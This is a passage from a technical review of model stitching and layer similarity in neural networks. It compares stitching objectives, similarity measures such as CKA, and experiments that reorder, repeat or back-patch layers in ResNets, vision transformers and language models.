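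A stitching experiment should therefore use a real activation as each replacement, such as the nearest one in a large collection recorded from the receiver. It would also need a control that replaces the receiver's own test activations in the same way, to measure how much replacement alone lowers accuracy.

Another option is to penalise unusual outputs while training the stitch on the task. If a stitch from layer 8 into layer 1 still kept nearly all of the accuracy with an AUROC close to 0.5, unusual activations would not be necessary for that accuracy. The final check would need a separate detector, since a stitch might learn to pass the one used in training without producing normal activations.

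Grant and colleagues tried a similar penalty when transplanting part of one activation into another. The penalty pulls each altered activation towards an average of natural ones that encode the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the altered activations more like natural ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, training on this penalty alone reduced the distance between the distributions of altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for training on behaviour alone. So unusual activations can accompany success without being necessary for it, though these results are not about stitching.

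No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run either test on a deep-to-shallow stitch. The closest is *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* (2025), an early version of the work on invariance-aware stitching. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg trained stitches, without labels, to match the receiver's own activations at the join and at every later stitching point up to the last layer before the class scores. This objective penalises a stitch that reaches the right class through abnormal activations later in the receiver.

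Deep-to-shallow stitching still worked much better than shallow-to-deep stitching, and the difference emerged gradually as Athanasiadis and colleagues added terms for later layers to the objective. They concluded that the success of distant joins reflects how the networks work internally and isn't just an artefact of training on the task. This is evidence against the idea that a stitch needs the labels to exploit the receiver. It is weaker evidence on whether the activations are unusual, because the objective allows a larger error at the join in exchange for smaller errors later, and the researchers did not run a detector on the outputs.

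Mai and colleagues found that a stitch trained only to match the receiver's final features also stayed close to the receiver's normal activations at the join, about as close as one trained to match those activations directly. Final features contain many numbers per image, whereas a CIFAR-10 label only identifies one of ten classes, so the drift that Balogh and Jelasity observed may occur partly because labels constrain the stitch so little.

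In the revised version of the functional-alignment paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues changed the images instead of the activations. They added coloured pixels that revealed each image's class, a cue that neither network had seen in training, and trained stitches between layers at the same depth. They then swapped the pixels between classes to test how much the stitched networks relied on them. Stitches trained with every standard objective, including direct matching, made some use of the pixels. So a stitch can make it possible to reach the right answer in a way that neither network learned, but the experiment doesn't show whether this involves unusual activations. Running layer-specific detectors on those stitches, and on the label-free deep-to-shallow ones, would help answer that.

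## Whether stricter training recovers the matching layer

Task-loss training only requires the stitch's output to lead to the right answer, so it can succeed between layers that have little in common. A stricter objective might succeed only between matching layers. To find out, Balogh and Jelasity checked how often different measures, including stitching scores, identify the matching layer.

### Two identification tests

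The experiments used ten ResNet-18s and ten ViT-Ti transformers trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, with average accuracies of 93.6% and 88.9%. The first test, self-stitching, joined each network to itself at every combination of layers. A layer passed if it scored highest when joined to itself. A ResNet-18 has eight blocks and a ViT-Ti has twelve, which gives 80 and 120 cases across the ten networks of each type.

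Kornblith and colleagues proposed the second test, in which a layer should score highest with the layer at the same position in another network of the same design. Ten networks form 45 pairs, which gives 360 cases for the ResNets and 540 for the transformers. In both tests, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for ResNet-18 and 8.3% for ViT-Ti.

Balogh and Jelasity compared linear CKA and PWCCA with stitching and with the orthogonal Procrustes distance (OPD). OPD rotates or reflects one layer's activations $A$ to fit the other's, $B$, as closely as possible, and measures what remains:

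$$\mathrm{OPD}(A,B) = \min_{R^{\top}R=I}\|B-AR\|_F^2$$

Direct matching appears twice in the results because it is scored both by the remaining distance between the stitch's output and the receiver's activation and by the stitched network's relative accuracy.

| Measure | ResNet-18, same layer | ResNet-18, matching layer in another network | ViT-Ti, same layer | ViT-Ti, matching layer in another network |
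|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training | 63.75% | 35.28% | 24.17% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66.39% | 100% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 92.50% | 100% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96.11% | 100% | 34.81% |
| OPD | 100% | 19.17% | 100% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 12.50% | 100% | 8.33% |

Most of the perfect scores follow from the definitions. A layer's CKA with itself is 1, and its distance from itself is 0. Direct matching of a layer to itself gives the identity map, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. The self-stitching test is therefore demanding only for task-loss training, which found the right layer in 51 of 80 ResNet cases and 29 of 120 transformer cases. Balogh and Jelasity started every task-trained stitch from the direct-matching solution, so the failures in the remaining cases arose during training.

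Some of the failures may come down to very small differences in accuracy. In their ResNet-18 grid, every deep-to-shallow join kept at least 97% of the network's accuracy, and on 10,000 test images a difference of 0.1 percentage points is only ten images. A wrong match is therefore weak evidence that the winning layer is more similar, but it shows that accuracy barely separates the candidates. The problem also occurs beyond ten-class tasks. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched a ViT-Ti trained on ImageNet to itself, five epochs of task-loss training were enough to produce high scores between distant layers.

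Between ResNets, stricter training helps considerably in identifying the matching layer, but it accounts for only part of the improvement. When stitches are scored by accuracy, replacing task-loss training with direct matching raises identification from 35% to 66%. Scoring the same directly matched stitches by distance instead raises it to 92.5%, so nearly half of the total gain comes from changing the scoring method.

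### Why transformer layers are hard to tell apart

Every measure identified fewer than 35% of the matching layers between transformers. Balogh and Jelasity connect this with *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021). Using CKA, Raghu and colleagues found that ResNet layers fall into distinct early and late groups, while vision transformers have similar representations at nearly every depth.

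The likely cause is the shortcut that carries each block's input past its computation. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of what the shortcut carries, $z$, with that of what the block adds, $F(z)$. The ratio $\|z\|/\|F(z)\|$ was much higher in transformers than in ResNets, so each transformer block changes its input relatively little. They also trained transformers without shortcuts in one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, although removing the shortcuts from a middle block lowered performance by only 4%. This is strong evidence that shortcuts make the layers alike.

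Two layers with high CKA can still differ substantially. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports both CKA and the ordinary correlation between corresponding numbers in two layers of the same transformer. In the smaller of its two models, neighbouring layers had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation between the input to the first block and the final output was only 0.05, but their CKA was 0.58. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) likewise cautions that two layers can have a high CKA while encoding different features.

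These results suggest that many of the transformer errors are near misses, in which a measure picks a neighbour of the right layer. The identification rates can't confirm this, because they count a match one layer away and a match ten layers away as equally wrong. Transformers aren't always this difficult, though. In the test by Kornblith and colleagues, CKA identified at least 74% of sublayers in translation models.

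As in the original test, a wrong match may also reflect a real similarity between layers at different positions. Raghu and colleagues found such similarities between a transformer and a ResNet. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the first quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled the next third. The matched layers came in the same order in both networks, but at very different relative depths.

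### What is left of the case for direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing behaviour. The transformer results weaken that recommendation, since 25% is well above chance but too low to locate a layer. Balogh and Jelasity also ran a test that gives partial credit for near misses.

For this test, they trained a linear classifier on every layer of every network and took the layer with the most accurate classifier as the reference. A good similarity measure should rate layers as similar to the reference if their classifiers are about as accurate. The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) between the difference in classifier accuracy and the measured dissimilarity, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

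| Networks | Linear CKA | Direct matching, by distance | Direct matching, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ViT-Ti, CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ViT-Ti, SVHN | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.95 | not significant | 0.96 |
| ViT-Ti, ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Direct matching does well throughout when scored by accuracy, including on the transformers. But with accuracy scoring, it found only 12% of matching transformer layers in the identification test. Scoring by distance was much better at identification but is unreliable here. Neither score does well on both tests, so the case for direct matching depends on which one a researcher uses and for what purpose.

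The ranking test also favours the accuracy version somewhat, because it compares one accuracy measure with another. Even so, a correlation of 0.92 alongside an identification rate of 12% fits the idea of bands of similar layers. Direct matching can put transformer layers in roughly the right order without identifying which one is the counterpart.

### When imitation fails

Hernandez and colleagues also trained stitches to imitate the receiver but could not get high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity got high accuracy from direct matching when the layers were similar. Both groups used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, so the architecture and the task are unlikely to explain the conflict.

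The two studies differ mainly in how they fitted the stitch. Hernandez and colleagues used gradient descent on the squared error for thirty epochs. Balogh and Jelasity used the pseudoinverse to solve exactly for the best stitch on 100 training images. Because a 1×1 convolution applies the same map at every grid position, each position in each image serves as a training example. If a layer outputs a 4×4 grid of 512 channels, 100 images provide 1,600 examples for fitting the 513 parameters of each output channel.

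For an affine stitch, the squared error has no false minima, so gradient descent heads for the same solution. But it gets there slowly along directions in which the sender's activations vary little. Weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, also changes the solution itself. Suppose the sender's activations have variance $\sigma^2$ along a direction unrelated to the others, and the best weight for that direction is $w^*$. With weight decay $\lambda$, training on the squared error settles at

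$$w = \frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2+\lambda}\,w^*$$

Hernandez and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 for their task-trained stitches, which they chose because it worked well for training whole ResNets. If they kept it for the imitating stitches, a direction with a variance of 0.005 would get half its proper weight. This could hurt accuracy, because Csiszárik and colleagues found that a direction's variance is a poor guide to how much information it carries.

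An exact fit doesn't guarantee success either. Csiszárik and colleagues solved the same least-squares problem for networks joined at equal depth. The stitches did fairly well in almost every case on a simple ten-layer network and at some early and middle layers of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at several other ResNet-20 layers. ResNet-20 has far fewer channels than ResNet-18, and task-trained stitches in the same study improved as the networks got wider. So direct matching may need both a good fit and a wide network.

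Poor fitting therefore seems the most likely explanation for the conflict, though it has not been tested. Solving for Hernandez and colleagues' imitating stitches exactly, rather than by gradient descent, on their own networks would settle the question. If accuracy stayed low even between layers at the same position, the cause would have to be something other than gradient descent.

### Matching what the receiver computes later

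Direct matching has a weakness that better fitting can't remove. It treats all errors of the same size as equally bad, but the receiver's later layers amplify some errors and suppress others. If $a$ is the receiver's normal activation and $e$ is a small error in the stitch's output, then

$$g_{>j}(a+e) \approx g_{>j}(a) + Je$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the rest of the receiver responds to small changes. Suppose $J$ multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1. An error of 0.1 in the first number becomes an error of 1 in the output, while an error of 1 in the second becomes only 0.1. Direct matching would prefer the first error, although its effect is ten times as large.

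Mai and colleagues observed this kind of amplification when they stitched large vision models. Direct matching left tiny errors at the join, around 0.001, but much larger ones at the receiver's final layer, especially when the join came early. Their alternative, final feature matching, minimises the error at the final layer instead. With $L$ for the last layer before the classifier and $g_{j+1:L}$ for the receiver's layers from $j+1$ to $L$, the objective is

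$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\|g_{j+1:L}\big(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))\big)-g_{\le L}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

This objective needs no labels. Mai and colleagues used it to pre-train the stitch, a small two-layer network, and then trained the stitch on the task loss. The table shows the resulting accuracy on satellite photographs of 62 types of place.

| Pre-training | DINOv2 into SigLIP2, layer 2 | DINOv2 into SigLIP2, layer 22 | SigLIP2 into DINOv2, layer 2 | SigLIP2 into DINOv2, layer 22 |
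|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 68.6% | 38.7% | 70.1% |
| Direct matching | 33.1% | 70.3% | 35.8% | 72.1% |
| Final feature matching | 51.7% | 71.8% | 53.8% | 72.2% |

When DINOv2 was joined to SigLIP2 at layer 2, training on the task loss alone reached 25.1%, and pre-training on final features raised this to 51.7%. Both runs used the same models, layer and type of stitch, so the low score came from poor training, not a mismatch between the layers. Mai and colleagues think the error signal from the labels gives too little guidance after passing back through 22 frozen layers. Almost all of the gain came from pre-training. A linear classifier trained on the pre-trained stitched model's features already reached 51.4%.

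Mai and colleagues only joined layers at equal depth, including in their appendices, so their experiments can't show whether final feature matching recovers the matching layer. Their self-stitching controls do show that accuracy remains a poor measure of similarity under this training, because stitching a model to itself gave lower accuracy than stitching a different model into it. At layer 14, SigLIP2 stitched to itself reached 62.0%, compared with 68.0% for DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP2. DINOv2 stitched to itself reached 59.7%, compared with 69.6% for SigLIP2 stitched into DINOv2.

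Higher accuracy does not imply greater similarity. If it did, each receiver's layer 14 would resemble the other model's layer 14 more than itself. Mai and colleagues interpret the improvement as a combination of the two models' strengths. That makes stitching more useful for building models, but the best-scoring sender layer may simply supply better features without being the most similar.

The label-free objective that Athanasiadis and colleagues introduced in 2025, functional latent alignment, adds up the errors at the join and at each later stitching point:

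$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{l=j}^{L} c_l\,\frac{\big\|g_{j+1:l}\big(T_\theta(f_{\le i}(x))\big)-g_{\le l}(x)\big\|}{\big\|g_{\le l}(x)\big\|}\right]$$

For $l=j$, the term compares the stitch's output with the receiver's activation. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activation stops layers with large activations from dominating. The weights $c_l$ sum to 1 and are equal by default. Putting all the weight on $c_j$ gives a form of direct matching and putting it all on $c_L$ gives a form of final feature matching, so the objective covers the range between them.

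### Scoring both directions

In the first version of the functional-alignment paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues cut ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and a ResNet-18 without shortcuts at nine points each. They trained stitches for all 81 combinations of points, including those at unequal depths. The advantage of deep-to-shallow joins persisted, so matching all the later layers does not by itself make the same-depth layer stand out.

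Direct matching showed a similar asymmetry near the diagonal. In self-stitching, for example, it scored higher from layer 5 into layer 3 than from layer 3 into layer 5. The pattern did not hold for the most distant deep-to-shallow joins. Direct matching therefore narrows the region of high scores without making it symmetrical.

Athanasiadis and colleagues found a simple way to recover the matching layer, which is to average the scores for the two directions:

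$$\bar{s}(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{i\to j}+s_{j\to i}\big)$$

Here $s_{i\to j}$ is the score for stitching layer $i$ into layer $j$. In self-stitching, averaging the scores from both directions identified corresponding layers accurately. Balogh and Jelasity's task-trained ResNet-18 stitches show why this works. Stitching layer 8 into layer 1 gave a relative accuracy of 1.00, but the reverse gave 0.40. Their average is 0.70, below the 1.00 that each layer scored when stitched to itself.

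However, averaging would find the right layer even if the scores contained no information about representations. Suppose a stitched network's score depended only on how many layers it ran, so that in a network of $n$ layers

$$s_{i\to j} = \min\Big(1,\;1+\frac{i-j}{n}\Big)$$

Every deep-to-shallow join would then score 1, and a shallow-to-deep join would lose $1/n$ for each layer it skipped. The average would be

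$$\bar{s}(i,j) = 1-\frac{|i-j|}{2n}$$

This is highest when $i=j$, so the averaged score would pass the identification test every time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that matching layers hold especially similar representations, because the penalty for skipping layers is enough to produce a pass.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to require stitching in both directions. It defines two layers as functionally similar only if a good stitch exists each way. In its example, a single layer's input can always be stitched to its output by the layer itself, but a stitch from the output back to the input will probably fail if the layer has discarded information.

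That example implies the opposite of what happens in the stitching grids, where shallow-to-deep joins fail. They fail because an affine stitch is too simple to reproduce the layers it skips. Deep-to-shallow joins can work because a classifier doesn't need most of the detail that the sender discards. The direction that fails therefore depends on the type of stitch and on the task.

### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

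The objectives above all train the stitch on ordinary images. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues changed the images as well. Two networks may agree on ordinary images while ignoring different things, such as colour in one and texture in the other. Their invariance-aware stitching is designed to expose such differences:

1. Start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the sender's activation at the join is almost the same as for a training image $x$. The new input, $x'$, satisfies
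$$\frac{\|f_{\le i}(x')-f_{\le i}(x)\|}{\|f_{\le i}(x)\|}\le\rho$$
for a small tolerance $\rho$.
2. Do this for every training image.
3. Train the stitch on the new inputs, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

The sender represents $x'$ and $x$ almost identically, so the stitched network $h$ gives almost the same output for both. Training $h(x')$ to match the receiver's output $g(x')$ therefore pulls $h(x)$ towards $g(x')$ too. The test then compares $h(x)$ with $g(x)$, which match only if the receiver also gives similar outputs for $x'$ and $x$. Training on class labels would not test this similarity, because $x'$ keeps the label of $x$ and the receiver's own response to $x'$ never enters the objective.

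Athanasiadis and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a stricter score, which compares all of the class probabilities:

$$\frac{g(x)^{\top}h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)^{\top}g(x),\;h(x)^{\top}h(x)\big)}$$

If the receiver gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the stitched network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both choose the same class, but the score is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71.

The new training exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed. Agreement fell much more sharply than with ordinary stitching when networks relied on different image cues. With direct matching or functional latent alignment, the stitches largely stopped using the coloured pixels that revealed each image's class. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images looked less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

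The method has difficulties with transformers. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a ViT-Base to itself at the same layer on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. A stitch trained on the receiver's output probabilities did not find the identity map, which they counted as a failed check.

The revised paper reports results for joins at equal depth, so it is unknown whether invariance-aware training would lower the scores of deep-to-shallow joins. There is reason to expect that it would, because a late layer discards much of the information in an image, and many of its matching inputs should therefore produce very different activations in a receiver's early layers. But late layers of two different networks may discard different information, and agreement in the existing tests mostly declined with depth. The same-depth layer might then score poorly as well, leaving no clear peak. The experiment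 would need only nine sets of new images to cover all 81 joins in a ResNet-18 grid, because the images depend only on the sender's layer.

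## Feeding late activations to early layers without a trained stitch

When a join with a trained stitch works, the stitch may be partly responsible. A few experiments avoid this problem by feeding a late activation directly into an earlier layer. This is possible inside a single network with shortcut connections, because its layers already share a set of coordinates.

### One running vector

Each residual block adds a correction to its input. Let $y_i$ be the activation after block $i$ and $f_i$ that block's correction, as in the notation of Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. From block $j$ to a later block $k$, the corrections add up:

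$$y_k = y_j + \sum_{i=j+1}^{k} f_i(y_{i-1})$$

In a residual network, the late activation $y_k$ is the early activation $y_j$ plus the outputs of the blocks between them. These are added entry by entry, so if the fifth entry of $y_j$ is high for striped objects, the fifth entry of $y_k$ is too, unless some block has cancelled it. In a network without shortcuts, each layer produces a new vector, and the fifth entry can mean something unrelated in each layer.

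Block $j+1$ normally receives $y_j$. If it receives $y_k$ instead, it computes $y_k + f_{j+1}(y_k)$. No conversion is necessary because $y_k$ has the same shape and coordinates as $y_j$. Whether the correction $f_{j+1}(y_k)$ is sensible depends on how far $y_k$ is from $y_j$. If $y_j$ is $(4, 1)$ and the corrections from blocks $j+1$ through $k$ add up to $(0.2, -0.3)$, the block receives $(4.2, 0.7)$, which is close to its normal input. If they add up to $(-6, 5)$, it receives $(-2, 6)$, which may be unlike anything it received in training.

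The shortcut also allows accuracy to stay the same even if the early block makes no use of the late activation. Suppose $y_k$ already contains the network's answer. The early block can only add to this vector, so if it adds little when given an unfamiliar input, the answer passes through intact. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows that the early block did no harm, but a corrected answer is better evidence that it used the late activation.

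In a ResNet, layers share coordinates only within a stage, because the number of channels changes between stages. Most transformers keep the same width from the first layer to the last, so any layer can take any other layer's output as input.

### Deleting and swapping blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted one block's correction at a time and left its shortcut in place. Most deletions had no noticeable effect on the error, but deleting a block that shrinks the feature maps raised it modestly. They also trained a 15-layer VGG network with 128 channels in every layer, so that the shapes would still match after a deletion. Removing any one of its layers reduced accuracy to chance, so matching shapes are not enough to keep a network working after a deletion.

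With ten of its 54 blocks deleted, the ResNet still classified about 80% of images correctly. But deletion only sends early activations to later blocks. Veit and colleagues also sent late activations to some early blocks by swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks of the same shape. The error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

These swaps never moved a block to another stage, but in an eight-block ResNet-18, only four of the 28 deep-to-shallow joins stay within a stage. Hernandez and colleagues also joined separately trained networks, which don't share coordinates even within a stage. Their deep-to-shallow joins must therefore have worked for another reason.

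### Blocks as repeated refinement

Veit and colleagues compared a ResNet to a large collection of shallow networks, since an image can pass through or around each block. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, objected that this leaves open how a block copes with changing inputs. They proposed that all the blocks in a stage estimate the same features, roughly at first and then more precisely. If $a^k$ is a feature's value after block $k$ and $A$ is the value it is approaching, the estimate should be right on average:

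$$\mathbb{E}[a^k - A] = 0$$

On this view, an early block that receives a late activation from its own stage gets a better estimate of features it already processes, but the features change from one stage to the next.

Greff and colleagues tested the condition on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The error averaged close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the blocks' estimates were too low.

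This is fairly weak support for refinement. A block that added entirely new information would also pass, as long as its corrections averaged zero over many images. The shrinking spread is hard to avoid if $A$ is taken from the end of the stage. With three unrelated corrections of variance 1 still to come, the remaining variance is 3, and it falls to 2, 1 and 0 as the blocks run. A more direct test is to run the same block again and see whether its correction is smaller the second time. Experiments on language models come close to this.

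### Reordering the layers of a language model

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, took Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, and changed how its middle layers ran without any further training. They tried five treatments on ranges of different lengths:

- running the layers in random order, averaged over ten orders
- running them in reverse
- running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results
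- skipping them
- replacing each of them with a copy of the centre layer

The list is ordered from least to most harmful, by median score on tests of science, common sense, mathematics and word prediction. The first four treatments reduced performance gradually as they affected more layers. Such changes were tolerable only in the model's middle layers, and skipping an early layer was catastrophic.

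Reversing the layers is the most relevant treatment here because it gives earlier layers activations that later layers have already changed. This worked better than skipping the layers, so they must have made some use of activations from the wrong depth.

Replacing middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced performance to chance. Skipping those layers did much less damage, so the harm came from the repetition. Sun and colleagues found that the copies pushed activations out of the space that the middle layers normally share. That is evidence against simple refinement, in which a layer should have less to correct each time it runs.

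The results fit better with the idea that layers make largely separate contributions. The order of such contributions matters little, but adding the same one ten times distorts the sum. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in the second half of the language models they studied, where layers did not build on intermediate results from earlier layers.

The separation is incomplete, because reordering hurt performance more on mathematics than on common-sense questions. With some layers in parallel, the model set up a shopping problem correctly and then calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50. Another model, Pythia-6.9B, was less robust to reordering. Sun and colleagues also tested BERT, an older language model, but its standard evaluation includes further training, which lets the layers adapt to their new order.

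### Running a block of layers twice

Suppose a model runs layers 1 to 20, then returns to layer 11 and continues to the end. On its second run, layer 11 receives the output of layer 20. This is a deep-to-shallow self-stitch that passes activations through unchanged.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated and skipped every contiguous block of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Repeating a block feeds its output back into its first layer, with no trained stitch between them. They scored each version on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The results can be laid out by pairs of layers, as in a stitching grid, but neither repeating nor skipping worked for every block. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when the repeated or skipped block crossed layer 6.

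By contrast, every trained deep-to-shallow join worked well in Balogh and Jelasity's self-stitched ResNet-18. The two experiments used very different networks and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a trained stitch helps considerably in the most distant joins, where early layers may be unable to use an untransformed late activation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why repetition can do harm even when the repeated layers cope with their input. Let $F(x)$ be the total correction that a block of layers makes to $x$. Running the block twice gives

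$$x + F(x) + F\big(x+F(x)\big)$$

If a block is applied twice to an input $x$ and its second correction resembles the first, $F(x)$, the result is about $x + 2F(x)$, but later layers were trained to receive $x + F(x)$. In one test, six plain passes through a block lowered average accuracy over 16 tasks by 17.7 percentage points, to 37.9%.

Chen and colleagues instead take $K$ smaller steps:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tfrac{1}{K}F(x_k)$$

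With $K=2$, the two half-corrections add up to roughly one normal correction. The table shows how this affected the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B-Base for different numbers of looped layers around the middle.

| Layers looped | Change in average accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

In the last row, the first layer receives an equal mixture of its usual input and the last layer's output. The large loss fits Westerhoff and colleagues' finding that the earliest layers differ from the rest.

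The small steps preserve accuracy better than plain repetition, but they are a weaker test of whether early layers accept late activations, because the block's input on the second pass is a mixture that is half its normal input.

### How searching and training weaken the evidence

Most reported gains from repetition depend on choosing the right layers, and a search over many blocks will find some that help by chance. Testing the choice on new material is the best safeguard. In the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, the developer describes repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, which took the modified model to the top of a public leaderboard. The developer had chosen the layers using mathematics questions and a separate benchmark, so the leaderboard was at least a partial check on that choice.

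Chen and colleagues tested one larger Qwen model, choosing the layers before scoring anything. Accuracy rose on all eight question sets, by 0.19 to 1.14 percentage points. This is good evidence of a small but real effect.

Other papers differ on which layers to repeat. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating four middle layers, while *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports that duplicating the initial layers often improved performance. Eyal and colleagues duplicated only the attention part of each layer, so the results don't directly conflict.

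Searching separately for each question weakens the evidence much more. Westerhoff and colleagues looked for combinations of skipped and repeated blocks that turned a wrong answer into a right one. They found many, but undoing a single change usually broke the correction. They also trained a small network to choose a combination for each question. With a prompt that kept the answer format intact, the network's first choice was always the model's normal order. On MMLU-Pro, the combinations relied partly on the position of the right answer among the options, so a correction did not always mean better reasoning.

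If a model works only after further training, that is poor evidence that its original layers could accept late activations. In *One Model, Two Paths*, Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) train a language model to work both normally and with its middle layers repeated. When they train only the looped version, the normal one gets worse, which shows that the layers change to suit the loop. Such training also doesn't make layers interchangeable, since *From Growing to Looping* reports that models trained with loops tolerate swapped layers less well than ordinary ones.

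### Back-patching

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) moved a single token's activation instead of repeating the whole computation. They studied prompts that require two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. They found that models usually complete the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact that the second step requires.

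Their method, back-patching, gives the model another chance to use its early layers:

1. Run the prompt and record one token's activation at a late layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, and at an earlier layer replace that token's activation with the recorded one.
3. Let the model continue normally and generate its answer.

Biran and colleagues tested questions that the models got wrong despite giving both facts correctly when asked for each separately. They tried the method on the last token of the first step ("Imagine") and on the last token of the prompt ("is"). They counted a question as corrected if the model answered it correctly with at least one pair of layers.

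| Model | Corrected, first-step token | Corrected, last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These corrections are stronger evidence of use than unchanged accuracy, because the late activation had not led to the right answer the first time. But the scoring is generous. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source is later than the target. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of correcting a question, at least one would succeed

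$$1 - 0.998^{496} \approx 63\%$$

of the time. Real pairs aren't independent, and successes clustered in particular regions of the grid, which makes pure luck unlikely. For the last token in LLaMA 2 13B, patches from upper layers into lower ones worked best. Even so, the percentages can't be compared with the scores in a stitching grid, because a different pair of layers may have corrected each question. Biran and colleagues accept that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

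*Patchscopes* (2024) reports a similar two-step experiment on Vicuna 13B that tested both deep-to-shallow and shallow-to-deep transfer. Patches worked better on average when the target layer was no later than the source layer, and targets between layers 6 and 16 worked best. This is evidence that deep-to-shallow transfer has an advantage, but only 46 questions met the conditions for the test.

The reason for the corrections is also disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) attributes them to weak recall in the early layers, which a late activation strengthens, rather than to a first step that finished too late. Both explanations require early layers to get something useful from a late activation, so the dispute doesn't undermine the evidence for shared coordinates.

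### Depth up-scaling

Engineers have also built larger models by repeating layers permanently. In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) started with two copies of the 32-layer model Mistral 7B. They removed the last eight layers from the first copy and the first eight from the second, then joined the rest into a 48-layer model. The output of layer 24 therefore enters layer 9, and layers 9 to 24 appear twice.

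Kim and colleagues chose this arrangement to limit the jump, because joining two complete copies would have sent the output of layer 32 into layer 1. Even with the smaller jump, the model at first performed worse than the original, but it recovered quickly with further training on text. The finished model averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B.

The final score shows that the method can produce a good model, but not that layer 9 could use layer 24's output, because the weights changed during training. The score also doesn't separate the effect of extra layers from that of extra training. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) includes a suitable control, the original model trained further without added layers. It also describes LLaMA PRO, which initially sets the inserted layers' contributions to zero. This avoids the initial drop, but no layer has to handle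 an unfamiliar activation at the start.

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model expanded to 48 layers by duplicating layers from the 7th to the 29th. The expanded model performed about as well as the original before any further training. The developers had chosen layers whose outputs closely resembled their inputs. Repeating such layers should do little harm, so the result is only modest evidence that early layers can use late activations.

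### Joins between different language models

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *NinaXander* that separately trained language models don't share coordinates, even if they have the same width and depth. Joining them therefore requires a conversion, as it does for image networks.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, avoided this problem in their first experiments by using two copies of the same model. One copy was given a person's location, and the other had to name the country. They replaced the second copy's last-token activation with one from the first, and the second copy then did almost as well as a single model given all the information. They tried all 900 combinations of layers 1 to 30, including unequal depths, on this task and a similar one, then chose layer 26 in both copies for their later tests. For models with different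 coordinates, they propose a trained linear map.

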